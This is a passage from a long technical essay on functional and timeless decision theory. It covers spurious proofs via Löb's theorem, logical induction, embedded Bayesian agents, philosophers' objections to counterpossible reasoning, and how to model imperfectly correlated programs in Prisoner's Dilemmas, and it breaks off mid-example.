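An agent that reasons about its own output can run into the same trouble as a program that always returns Low, which one might say is hardly an agent. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10. It first looks for a proof of the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing". If it finds one, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. This procedure looks harmless because the statement seems false.

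Now suppose that a proof exists. The agent takes $5 and gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true. It does not take $10, so the second half is true as well. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and Peano Arithmetic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, whenever Peano Arithmetic proves that a statement is true if it has a proof, it also proves the statement. Therefore a proof does exist, and the agent takes $5.

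Soares and Fallenstein's procedure avoids this trap when it reasons about itself, for a reason they credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Suppose Peano Arithmetic could prove that the agent does not return some policy π. It would then also prove that π leads to the best outcome, so the search would end in its first round. The search could not end at π, because Peano Arithmetic would then have proved something false. If it ended at another policy, the agent would return that policy and really get the best outcome. So unless the agent gets the best outcome, Peano Arithmetic cannot rule out any policy, and no proof the search finds can depend on ruling one out. In the example with the money, the search would first look for a way to get $10, and would find the genuine proof that taking $10 is one.

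This protects the agent only when it reasons about itself, and only because the search begins with the best outcome. A graph avoids spurious proofs more directly, because the intervention do(output = Med) deletes the equation that makes the output Low before anyone works out what follows. In a proof search, the definition of A() remains among the premises, so supposing a different output produces a contradiction. But deletion works only if someone has already decided which other facts depend on the output, and the proof search was supposed to make that unnecessary.

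### Learning which outputs go together

An agent could also use probabilities instead of proofs and condition on "A() = π". It would then need good probabilities for the outputs of programs it has not finished running. Dai's "mathematical intuition" was a placeholder for a source of these probabilities. Logical induction, which uses market prices as probabilities for mathematical statements, is a candidate source.

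Such prices can reflect experience as well as proof. If two programs have given the same answer to a thousand problems, traders can profit by betting that they will agree on the next one, until prices reflect this. Suppose that a share in "I cooperate" costs 50 cents, a share in "we both cooperate" costs 45 cents, and a share in "I defect and the other player cooperates" costs 5 cents. Dividing the joint prices by 50 cents gives *q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1, so the agent cooperates. The agent has learned the correlation without anyone finding the two programs' common parts, which no existing method for drawing logical nodes can do.

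The problem arises when the agent learns to predict its own choices. If it nearly always defects, the price of "I cooperate" might fall to a tenth of a cent. The price of "we both cooperate" can then be anything from zero to a tenth of a cent, so a tiny change in that price can move *q* from 0 to 1. Traders have little to gain from correcting a mistake in *q*, because a bet on what happens if the agent cooperates pays out only if it cooperates.

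If the agent gathered evidence by occasionally cooperating at random, its record would show what happens when a random device chooses its move. A twin with its own random device would usually defect then, so the agent would conclude that cooperating leads to a worse outcome than defecting. Yet the two programs' moves would still match when both choose by deliberating. Prices measure how often outputs go together, but the agent also needs to know which of those correlations would still hold if it chose differently.

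### Hypotheses about whole universes

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, put the correlation into the agent's hypotheses. A conventional Bayesian learner has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own behaviour as something separate. In their theory, each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including what the agent itself will do. The agent's own act is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what other agents will do:

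P(other's act | my act) = Σ P(universe | my act) · P(other's act | universe).

All these probabilities are also conditional on what has happened so far. In the repeated games they study, the players choose independently within each universe, so any correlation comes from the agent's uncertainty about which universe is the real one. They call it "functional similarity" when an agent's policy carries information about its environment, including the other agents in it. They expect this to be common because AI systems can share a base model and separate agents often arrive at similar solutions to the same problem.

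One of their examples shows such an agent discovering its twin. Two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over, each caring only about the current round. Each gives a probability of α to the hypothesis that the other is an exact copy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from a pool of possible policies. Let *m* be the probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far. If both players have always defected, the probability that they are copies is now

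α / (α + (1 − α)*m*),

since a copy was bound to match and an independent player had only a probability of *m* of doing so. This is also the difference between *q* and *r*, because the agent's next move is informative about the other's only if they are copies. The agent therefore cooperates once the probability exceeds one half.

Suppose α is 0.1 and *m* halves with each of the first few rounds. The probability that the other player is a copy rises from 0.1 to 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four. Both agents defect four times and cooperate from then on. If α is too small compared with the share of the pool that would defect forever, they never cooperate.

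The outcome depends on the prior, and Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that the agent's policy and its environment are always correlated to some extent under a Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to universes with shorter programs.

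This theory comes closer than the other proposals to replacing the logical node. Similarity between agents can be a matter of degree, and an agent can learn about it from play. The agent never has to suppose anything impossible, because it is unsure which policy it is running and gives every act some probability. Meulemans and colleagues present the theory as a way to capture the main intuitions of FDT using ordinary Bayesian inference. It is still far from anything one could build. Its ideal agents are incomputable, and they predict each other consistently only because they all consult the same oracle, an idealised device that answers questions no computer can.

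As these agents learn their own policies, they face the same difficulty as the traders. An agent may believe that departing from its usual policy would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It then never departs from the policy, so it never finds out that the belief is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies an equilibrium and that the agents' experience never contradicts.

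Their probabilities also do not distinguish similarity from influence. Meulemans and colleagues describe a conventional agent that gives some probability to the hypothesis that its opponent copies whatever move it makes. With a high enough prior, this agent also cooperates with its twin, but for the wrong reason, since it believes that its move causes the other's. The two agents behave alike as long as each makes its own choices. They would differ if an outsider forced one player's move, because similarity alone would not change the other player's move, just as tampering with the calculator in Mongolia does not change the display on Neptune. A graph with a logical node represents that difference explicitly.

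It matters in Evidential Blackmail too. The agents in this theory update on what they observe and then treat their next act as evidence, so one that understood the set-up would pay the $100 million on receiving the researcher's message. To refuse, it would have to evaluate whole policies in advance, which Meulemans and colleagues set aside as hard to formalise in their setting, or represent without a graph's missing arrow that paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

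## Objections to intervening on a logical fact

Unlike conditioning alone, a graph with a logical node distinguishes the similarity of two players from the influence of one on the other. But to use the node, an agent has to set a mathematical fact to a value that may differ from its true one. Critics object that such a supposition is impossible, that no experiment could check its consequences, and that nothing in the physical world determines which mathematical fact the agent should set.

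### Supposing that a function returns something else

A decision function that returns "cooperate" on a given input does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in all of them. If an FDT agent with this function asks what would happen if it defected on that input, it is therefore reasoning from a counterpossible, a conditional whose antecedent is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which presents the theory in a philosophy journal, uses the same notion of subjunctive dependence.

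Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless regard the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical", because people seem to cope with it. Mathematicians can work out what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false without knowing whether it is. People who notice that someone is predicting them can think sensibly about how the prediction depends on their decision. An agent needs to reason this way only about its own output, so it does not need a general theory of impossible suppositions.

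Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks mathematical practice counts against the theory. To prove by contradiction that there is no largest prime number, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including the contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An agent that reasoned this way about FDT returning "both boxes" could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, that it would hold a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square. Spurious proofs are a case of the same problem.

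Yudkowsky had already tried to answer this in a 2009 comment on the post *What Program Are You* (Hanson, 2009). Mathematicians accepted that the Taniyama conjecture, a claim about elliptic curves, implied Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved the conjecture. They did not accept "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem" in the same way, although it is equally valid in formal logic. So mathematicians have some notion of one mathematical fact bearing on another. Nobody had a formal account of that notion, and Yudkowsky used a "magic module" in its place, a name meant to remind him that he did not understand it. He described TDT as a "solution-fragment".

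The Taniyama example helps less than it seems to, because the mathematicians who studied the conjecture thought it might be true. An agent that can foresee its own choice is more like someone who has read a theorem's proof and then asks what would follow if the theorem were false.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent. While supposing that its function returns something else, the agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, and those axioms entail that the supposition is false. No probability function can assign a probability of 1 both to the axioms and to something they rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a theorem by James Joyce that derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, but the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities stay coherent under supposition.

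The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point about probabilities in a longer attack on the theory, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). In the comments, the researcher Abram Demski replies that logical induction has relaxed this requirement. He concedes that logical induction has so far produced only a kind of evidential conditional, and he calls defining logical counterfactuals a serious problem.

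A simpler reply for a small graph is that it stays coherent because it leaves out nearly all of arithmetic. If we set the product of 678 and 987 to 669,168 in the graph for the two calculators, both displays show 669,168. The model's three equations are consistent, and the probabilities over its variables are ordinary ones. A contradiction appears only if we add a node for the product's last digit and hold it at its true value, 6. Anyone who adds more arithmetic to the graph has to decide which facts change along with the product and which stay the same.

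Schwarz gives a case where these decisions matter. Suppose FDT returns different acts in two problems. If imagining a different answer to the first problem also changes the answer to the second, the agent may choose an act in the first because of the advantages of a different act in the second. Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose something possible: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Such an agent could exist, even if it would not be following FDT. But this brings back the view that ordinary causal variables are enough, which gives an agent no reason to cooperate with an isolated twin.

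Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that causal decision theorists face the same problem. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, yet causal decision theory requires it to imagine performing others. So anyone who denies that such an agent can control what its function returns should also deny that it can control what its body does.

The parallel is incomplete. A deterministic agent could not have acted otherwise given the past and the laws of nature, but it does act otherwise in some possible worlds where the past or the laws differ slightly. Philosophers have detailed accounts of how to choose among those worlds. Schwarz therefore denies that CDT requires anything logically impossible. An agent who considers taking one box is considering a world in which its decision-making also favours one box. Demski raises the problem for agents that are computer programs and know their own code,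 since what such an agent will do is itself a mathematical fact. Even then, a causal theorist can imagine that the agent had different code or that its hardware failed. TDT cannot avoid the problem this way, because it sets the output of one particular computation.

### What to hold fixed when a number changes

Philosophers of mathematics consider the same kind of supposition for reasons unrelated to choice. Some species of North American cicada emerge every 13 or 17 years, and a common explanation is that both numbers are prime. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators whose cycles last 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, while a 13-year cycle coincides only with cycles of 1 and 13. This explanation seems to imply that the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles if 13 were not prime. In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) try to explain how to evaluate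 such a claim.

The cicada model uses structural equations like those for the sprinkler. Each node stands for a statement and has the value 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A node with parents takes the lowest of their values. One node stands for the statement that a predator has a two-year cycle, and another for the statement that neither 13 nor 17 shares a factor with 2 or 3. Setting either node to 0 also changes the bottom node to 0, which makes it false that cicadas will evolve cycles of 13 and 17 years. Setting the mathematical node to 0 means cutting the arrows from the facts about primes that make its statement true, just as TDT cuts a computation's output off from whatever determines it.

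Baron and colleagues suppose that 13 has the factors 2 and 6 by replacing multiplication with a function that returns 13 for 2 and 6 and otherwise agrees with multiplication. Their general rule is to hold fixed as much mathematics as possible without contradiction. If there is more than one way to do this, the person asking chooses the one that interests them. They also hold fixed the correspondence between the numbers and the years of a cicada's life, so that 13 years divide into six periods of two years and the 13-year cycle stops being a good defence. They let every other correspondence between numbers and physical things break. If they held those fixed too, changing the numbers might turn gravity's inverse square law into an inverse cube law, and then galaxies would not form and cicadas would not exist.

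This rule answers one of MacAskill's objections. He says that when he imagines a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines one with no atoms or electrons, and so nothing of value, because the laws of nature depend on mathematics. Because the rule lets most of the correspondences break, physics can keep its ordinary arithmetic.

The rule is much less helpful with the twins. Suppose two calculators work out 2 × 6, one by looking it up in a table of products and the other by adding 6 and 6. If 2 × 6 were 13, we could keep the fact that 6 + 6 = 12 and give up the principle that multiplication is repeated addition, and the second calculator would show 12. Or we could keep the principle and change the sum, and it would show 13. Either choice can avoid a contradiction. A player whose twin runs the same calculation in a different form has to make the same choice, and whether it should cooperate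 depends on which option it picks.

The advice to keep only the relevant correspondence leads to a similar difficulty. A player could keep the correspondence between its decision function and its own move but drop the one between the function and its twin's move. It would then defect, as CDT recommends. TDT requires it to keep both. Baron and colleagues do not justify their selection. They assume that their claims about cicadas are true and work backwards to what must stay fixed. Decision theorists cannot do this for the twins, because they disagree about which claims are true.

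The proposal also has critics within its own field. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that it does not clearly avoid contradiction, and that there is sometimes no robust way to trace what else would change. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* also objects that numbers altered in this way are no longer the natural numbers.

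The impossibility of the supposition does not defeat TDT, since a graph can represent the supposition coherently and much mathematical reasoning resembles it. But TDT still needs a rule for what to hold fixed when making the supposition. Logic alone does not provide one, and the choice of rule would largely decide the dispute with CDT.

### An intervention that nobody can carry out

People who disagree about an arrow in one of Pearl's graphs can often settle it by experiment. The sprinkler graph implies that turning on a sprinkler wets the pavement and does not change the season, which anyone can test by turning one on. The graph also determines how often each combination of rain, sprinklers and wet pavements should appear in the records.

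An arrow from the product of 678 and 987 to a calculator's display cannot be tested with records or experiments. The product is the same in every trial, so it is not correlated with anything in the records. The correlation exists only in the probabilities assigned by people who have not done the multiplication. Nor can anyone set the product to another value to see what happens. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could make 17 composite either, whatever their resources.

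Defenders of the model compare a mathematical fact to the past, which nobody can change either, though we can still discuss whether a bottle would have broken if Suzy had not thrown a rock at it. But someone who doubts the answer about the bottle can set up more bottles and throw rocks at half of them. There is no equivalent test for a mathematical fact, because the nearest substitute for it is a different mathematical fact.

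Experiments that substitute for intervening on a logical fact provide some evidence. Suppose an experimenter enters random numbers into the two calculators. Changing the numbers only in Mongolia changes only the display there, while entering the same new numbers in both places changes both displays to the same product. After enough trials, the experimenter has good evidence that each display depends on the product of the numbers entered. But the trials only change which computation the machines perform, not what a given computation returns. The experimenter has to extrapolate from "a different multiplication would have produced a different display in both places" to "if this multiplication had had a different answer, both displays would have shown it".

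Yudkowsky claims that an agent can test TDT's predictions by trying the other act, so he invites Bob, the causal decision theorist, to take one box just once. The test has some force because it distinguishes the predictor from the gene in the gum case. Someone who gave up gum as an experiment would still have the same genes, but a predictor that could foresee Bob's experiment would have filled the box.

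Inviting Bob to take one box does not test the logical arrow. Bob used to take both boxes and now takes one because of the invitation. The invitation is a new input, so he is running a different computation, and the original one still returns "both boxes". If the predictor foresaw the invitation, an ordinary causal graph that includes the predictor's evidence can also explain why Bob gets the million.

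The problem is clearer with isolated twins that run the same computation and defect. If someone invites only one twin to cooperate, the other twin's input is different, so it still defects. If an experimenter sends both the same invitation, both may cooperate, but the experimenter has physically influenced both. If both receive the same invitation by coincidence, their moves will match, as everyone already expected. None of these trials shows what would have happened if the original computation had returned "cooperate".

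*Mathematical Causation*, a preprint in the philosophy of mathematics, argues that the way mathematics constrains the world is a kind of causation, because both relations have the same structure and behave alike under interventionist treatments. This view would justify drawing logical arrows, but it would not give us a way to test them. Structural equations can be written for any set of arrows, and in the sprinkler example we use experiments to decide which arrows to draw.

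Demski suspects that learning about logical dependence may be easier than it looks. A robot that played repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than to work out that the two run on separate computers. He admits that the robot would make this inference by accident, by applying methods for finding causes to a case they were not designed for. It would be unclear whether the robot had learned something true or made a mistake.

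The lack of a test is more damaging to TDT than the impossibility of the supposition. Without a test, agents cannot discover logical arrows by experiment, as they do causal ones, unless somebody finds a substitute for the missing intervention. The lack of a test does not rule out a more modest view, which Yudkowsky and Soares adopt when they compare an agent's hypotheticals to "notes on scratch paper". On this view, hypotheticals are tools for choosing and need not describe anything real, and their value depends on how well the agents who use them do.

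### Judging the theory by its results

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning roughly one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They have no formal definition of fairness, and their example shows why one is hard to find. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent is always punished and other agents may not be, which seems unfair even though the punishment depends only on what each agent does.

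Both critics reply that which agent does better depends on how one counts the results. Schwarz imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion and can avoid ruin with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do far better, though those who refuse may do better over a lifetime. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might care about the lifetime total, but denies that it determines which act is rational. He adds that the engineer could also get good results by building a CDT agent with a vengeful streak.

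In MacAskill's harsher example, you must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100, while Left is free but visibly contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying she had predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict your choices again.

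FDT recommends taking Left. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing *V* dollars. If your function returns "Left" on seeing the bomb, the simulation almost certainly returned "Left" too, so there was no bomb, and the expected loss is *V* divided by a trillion trillion. If it returns "Right", you lose $100. Left is therefore better unless *V* is more than 100 trillion trillion. But you can see the bomb, so you know that you will burn to death if you take Left and lose only $100 if you take Right. FDT therefore violates a principle MacAskill proposes, Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of the outcome of each option should take the best one.

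Demski replies that the agent is like a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. The disposition to take Left is better when judged by the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone looks into the boxes. Another commenter points out that the story does not specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left whatever you would do on seeing a bomb, because the two computations have different inputs. The bomb would then mean that the predictor had made her one mistake, and an updateless agent would also take Right, so the objection works only if the simulation saw a bomb.

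Schwarz also describes a person who is deciding whether to have children, knows that having them would make life miserable, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, this person would probably not exist. They prefer a miserable existence to none, so under FDT they should have children, and they end up much worse off than someone who follows CDT.

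These cases give many people reason to accept Guaranteed Payoffs, and anyone who accepts it has to reject FDT. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict about blackmail from neutral premises. A 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, describes the debate as at an impasse.

These cases, however, attack the way FDT treats observations, which one can give up while keeping the logical node. An agent could intervene on the output of its computation but hold fixed whatever it has already seen. It would take Right, because it sees the bomb in Left, and it would not have children, because it already exists. It would still take one box when the box is opaque, and it would still cooperate with an isolated twin. The drawback is that it would take both boxes when it can see the million, so predictors would rarely put the million in the box.

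### Which computation a system runs

An agent can intervene on the output of its own computation only if there is a fact about which computation that is. Hanson argues that there is no such fact, because we can divide any physical object into a program and its data in a vast number of ways. At one extreme, everything runs the same program, the laws of physics, and objects differ only in their data. At the other extreme, every distinct physical state is its own program, with no data. An agent told to choose as if it controlled its program's output could therefore choose as if it controlled every object in the universe, or only itself at this moment.

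Yudkowsky replies in the comments with the example of a calculator that displays 6 when someone types 3 + 3. The person can take this as the sum of 3 and 3, as a fact about what this circuit design does, as showing that 3 + 3 is even, or as showing that 2 × 3 is 6. Each reading may suggest something different about another calculator, but sound reasoning will never derive conflicting conclusions from them. So he sees no need to decide which computation the calculator "really" performs.

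That is right about observing a result, since true statements cannot conflict. It doesn't carry over to supposing a false result, such as the display showing a 7 for 3 + 3. If the supposition is about the sum of 3 and 3, every working calculator that adds those numbers would also have shown a 7. If it is about this circuit design, only calculators with the same design would have. An agent faces this ambiguity whenever it considers an option it will not take.

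Yudkowsky's other answer is more successful. The node stands for the output of TDT's own formula, and an engineer who builds an agent to evaluate that formula knows which part of the agent does so. A commenter adds that the division into program and data could be an input to the theory, as prior probabilities are. Yudkowsky's answer works less well for people, and Hanson asks which part of him is the program. Even an artificial agent will usually have to approximate the formula, and Yudkowsky leaves open whether its node should then stand for the exact formula or the approximation.

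MacAskill gives another version of the objection, also using calculators. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours would not and omits it where ours would show one. It might be computing the negative of each sum, or it might be computing the same thing as ours in a country where people write positive numbers with a minus sign. MacAskill thinks that only interpretation can decide between these, and that it is therefore arbitrary whether a predictor's simulation runs the same algorithm as the agent.

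Two systems can depend on the same fact even if they write it differently. In this example, the graph can have a node for the sum, with an arrow to each display. One display's equation copies the sum, and the other's adds or removes a minus sign. If the sum were different, both displays would be different, whatever people abroad mean by the sign. The same goes for a predictor whose simulation prints 0 where the agent would say "one box", as long as the predictor's machinery fills the box when it reads a 0.

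MacAskill has a stronger objection, which concerns what it takes for a physical process to carry out a computation. Most accounts require only some mapping from physical states to the steps of the computation, and there are very many mappings. Part of the US economy might happen to match the steps of the agent's algorithm. If so, when the agent imagined a different output, it would also have to imagine a different economy, which could affect its choice.

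One way to exclude such cases is to ask whether knowing the output would help anyone predict the process. Knowing the answer to a sum helps someone predict a calculator's display, but a mapping that somebody constructs afterwards, by pairing each state of the economy with a step they already know, does not help anyone predict the economy. This test fits the earlier definition of logical correlation. It also makes the correlation relative to what a reasoner knows, which Demski is willing to accept because Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective. He still regards the case of the economy as a serious obstacle, and thinks that a theory of consciousness may in any case need an account of which computations are running.

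In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose a formal account of what a physical system computes. Their agents have joint hypotheses about computations and physical states, and an operation called the "bridge transform" determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe executes. This shows that the question of what a system computes can have a precise answer within a theory, but critics can still ask why that answer should guide choice.

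Some predictors do not run anything like the agent's computation. MacAskill describes one that predicts that Scots will take one box and the English will take both. It seems that Yudkowsky and Soares would have to call this only a statistical link and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill also imagines a physical process that influences people's choices, like the gene in the gum case, as well as the contents of the box. He makes the process gradually more complicated until it amounts to a predictor. At some point a tiny change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. Demski answers that a slight change can also reverse CDT's advice, for example a change in the bias of a coin that determines which of two causal structures an agent faces.

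### Recognising one's own program

Even where the facts about computation are clear, an agent has to discover them. Suppose an agent can read the other player's source code and needs to know whether it is the agent's own decision procedure. The code may be in another programming language, or somebody may have deliberately made it hard to read without changing what it does.

No general method can tell whether two programs always behave alike. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P and then returns 0. If P eventually stops, the second program behaves like one that simply returns 0. Otherwise, it never returns anything. A method for comparing any two programs would therefore show whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case.

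TDT needs something narrower, since a logical node stands for a single computation. If two computations are certain to finish, one can run both and compare the results. But this doesn't help an agent that has not yet made its choice, because one of the computations is that choice. Matching results would also not be enough, since two unrelated programs may both return "cooperate" by coincidence. The agent has to find a reason in the code why the outputs must match.

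An agent will sometimes fail to recognise copies of itself. Yudkowsky accepts this in his reply to Hanson, and says that all the copies will then do worse, but that a sound reasoner will not be led into contradiction. Nor does the agent need to be certain that the scrambled program is its twin. With the payoffs used so far, it should cooperate once it thinks this is more likely than not, provided it expects a program that is not its twin to choose independently.

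Undecidability limits how well any agent can apply TDT, but it does not show that the theory is wrong, because two systems can run the same computation even when an agent cannot recognise that they do. The question of which computation a system runs is a more serious problem, because in some cases it may have no answer. This problem shows that TDT is incomplete for an agent built around an explicit formula, and it leaves unclear what TDT recommends for human beings, whose brains contain no such formula.

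Scrambled code also creates a problem that better recognition would not solve. If one player reads a clean copy of the program and its twin reads a scrambled one, they have different inputs. By Yudkowsky's definition, they are then performing different computations even though they run the same program, so a single output node no longer represents both.

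## Agents that are similar but not identical

A player who reads a clean copy of a program and a twin who reads a scrambled copy would probably make the same move. They perform different computations only because Yudkowsky counts every input as part of the computation, and by that standard two agents will hardly ever perform the same computation outside a thought experiment. Even Andy and his copy would no longer do so if somebody repainted a wall before 8 a.m. Yudkowsky considers a difference in wall colour and treats it as irrelevant. If no step of the reasoning depends on the colour, both computations return the same output, and one node can represent both.

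This works when we can see that a difference in the inputs or the code will not affect the output. For most pairs of similar agents, the differences sometimes affect the output.

### Matching four times out of five

Suppose two engineers who have never met write programs A and B. The programs have played thousands of Prisoner's Dilemmas against each other, always with the payoffs used above. The names, wording and background change each time, so every game is a new computation for both. Each program has cooperated in half the games, and their moves have matched in 80% of all games. The programs cannot communicate. A now faces B in a new game, and nobody has worked out what either will do.

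| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 40% | 10% |
| A defects | 10% | 40% |

A graph with one node for both outputs would put 50% in each of the matching cells and 0% in the others. Someone who trusted it would be willing to stake $100 to win 10 cents on the next two moves matching, and would lose the $100 one time in five. Two unconnected nodes would also be wrong, because their values would match only half the time. The graph needs a weaker link than a shared node, and there are several ways to draw one.

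One way is to draw an arrow from A's output to B's:

```
A = cooperate or defect, probability 1/2 each
B = A with probability 0.8, otherwise the opposite of A
```

Setting A to "cooperate" makes B cooperate with probability 0.8, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. Setting A to "defect" makes B cooperate with probability 0.2, so defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. A therefore cooperates. Conditioning on A's move gives the same values, so under either method A should cooperate when the programs match more than 75% of the time.

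But the arrow could just as well run the other way:

```
B = cooperate or defect, probability 1/2 each
A = B with probability 0.8, otherwise the opposite of B
```

An intervention on A now cuts the only arrow in the graph. B cooperates with probability 1/2 whatever A does, so A's expected utility is 1 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects.

The outputs might also have a common parent, Z. This could be a step that both programs go through, such as a rough first verdict on the game that each then revises in its own way:

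```
Z = cooperate or defect, probability 1/2 each
A = Z with probability 0.887, otherwise the opposite of Z
B = Z with probability 0.887, otherwise the opposite of Z
```

The moves match if both programs keep the first verdict or both abandon it, which has probability 0.887² + 0.113², or about 0.8. Intervening on A cuts the arrow from Z and does not change B, so defecting is again worth 2 and cooperating 1.

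| Link between the outputs | Chance that B cooperates if A is set to cooperate | Chance that B cooperates if A is set to defect | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow from A to B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Arrow from B to A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Common parent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If A could intervene on Z instead, it would cooperate, since setting Z to "cooperate" is worth about 1.89 and setting it to "defect" about 1.11. But under TDT, an agent sets the output of its own decision computation, and Z is only a step toward that output. An agent that identified with Z would need a reason to draw the boundary of its computation there.

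### Why the record does not settle the direction

All these graphs imply the same frequencies, so a record of past games, however long, cannot favour one over another. The same is true of two physical variables, but there we usually have other clues, such as rain coming before the wet pavement. The outputs of A and B have no such order, even if B's machine runs a year before A's, because what each program returns in a given game is a mathematical fact.

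A further variable would not necessarily help. Suppose the engineers found an intermediate result that screened off the two outputs from each other. It could be a common parent of both, or a link in a chain from A to B or from B to A, since all three structures would produce the same independence.

Overwriting A's move with a coin toss would not help either, because the nodes in these graphs stand for what the programs return, and the coin toss does not change that.

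Each agent could draw the arrow from its own output to the other's, since it is the one choosing, but combining A's and B's graphs would then create a loop. Identical twins don't have this problem, because they both intervene on the same node. A defender of TDT could reply that a graph with logical nodes describes a particular reasoner's uncertainty, so A and B can use different graphs. But each agent still needs a reason for drawing this arrow outwards that does not apply to every other correlation. If it drew every correlation as an arrow out of its own output, intervening would become conditioning, and its graph would include an arrow from chewing gum to having the gene.

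### Forecasts and mirrors

There is such a reason when one of the two computations is a forecast of the other. Yudkowsky compares a forecast that is likely but not certain to be right to the Rabin–Miller test, a fast way to check whether a large number is prime. The test runs several rounds, each using a randomly chosen smaller number. A prime passes every round. A number that is not prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing ten is less than one in a million. An exact method performs a different computation, but anyone who knew its answer would be almost certain of the test's result.

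The natural direction for the arrow is from whether the number is prime to the result of the test, because an unlucky choice of random numbers can make the result wrong without changing whether the number is prime. Yudkowsky similarly draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, though he calls the reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". With this arrow and a predictor who is right 80% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $800,000 and taking both has an expected value of $201,000.

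Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they expect the agent to, an arrow from the agent's algorithm to their forecast makes cooperating the better choice for the agent. The arrow's direction seems right because the programmers form their forecast by studying the agent.

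This graph can be wrong even if the predictor has a good record. A different predictor might follow the first half of an agent's calculation, note which way it is leaning, forecast that it will end there, and also be right 80% of the time. The leaning is then a common parent of the forecast and the decision. If the agent sets only its final output, the leaning and the forecast do not change, so the agent should take both boxes. TDT would thus give different advice about two predictors with identical records. One could object that the first half of the calculation is as much a part of the agent as the second, so supposing a different decision should include supposing a different leaning. That seems reasonable here, but it amounts to intervening on Z, and it raises the question of how far back in the calculation the supposed change should go.

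Soares and Fallenstein also describe "graphical UDT", a version of updateless decision theory that uses graphs. It needs a graph with both causal and logical connections, a node for the agent's algorithm, and some method of passing changes through the graph. It chooses as TDT does, except that it sets the node to whole policies. Soares and Fallenstein test it on an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the graph they want, the opponent's move has two parents: the agent's algorithm, A(), and a random variable, X, which determines whether the opponent mirrors or reverses A()'s choice. The expected values of the agent's two moves are then 1.6 and 1.4.

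Soares and Fallenstein do not know how to generate such a graph. A method that found every perfect copy of an algorithm would miss this opponent, which isn't a copy. The mirror is an easy case because its definition refers to A(), so a reader can see which of the two depends on the other. They say that a satisfactory theory must also cover algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it. The two engineers' programs are like this, since each is self-contained and neither engineer had the other's program in mind.

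Programs that can read each other's code can also cooperate in a way that does not depend on the direction of an arrow. Altair describes a program, due to Moshe Tennenholtz, that cooperates if and only if its opponent has the same source code. Two such programs defect against each other if their code differs by a single character. Vladimir Slepnev's less fragile version cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Given enough time to search for a proof, it can cooperate with a version of itself that has different code. Altair points out that it also "wastes" cooperation on opponents that always cooperate, against whom TDT would defect. An 80% matching rate does not help a program that relies on proof, because it can make B's cooperation likely but cannot prove anything about B's move in this game.

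### A chance of running the same computation

Imperfect agreement can also come from uncertainty about whether two agents run the same computation at all. Suppose there is a 60% chance that B runs exactly A's computation, and a 40% chance that it tosses a fair coin. Like the gene in the gum problem, a gating variable settles which of these B does:

```
output = what A's computation returns
gate   = same (probability 0.6) or different (probability 0.4)
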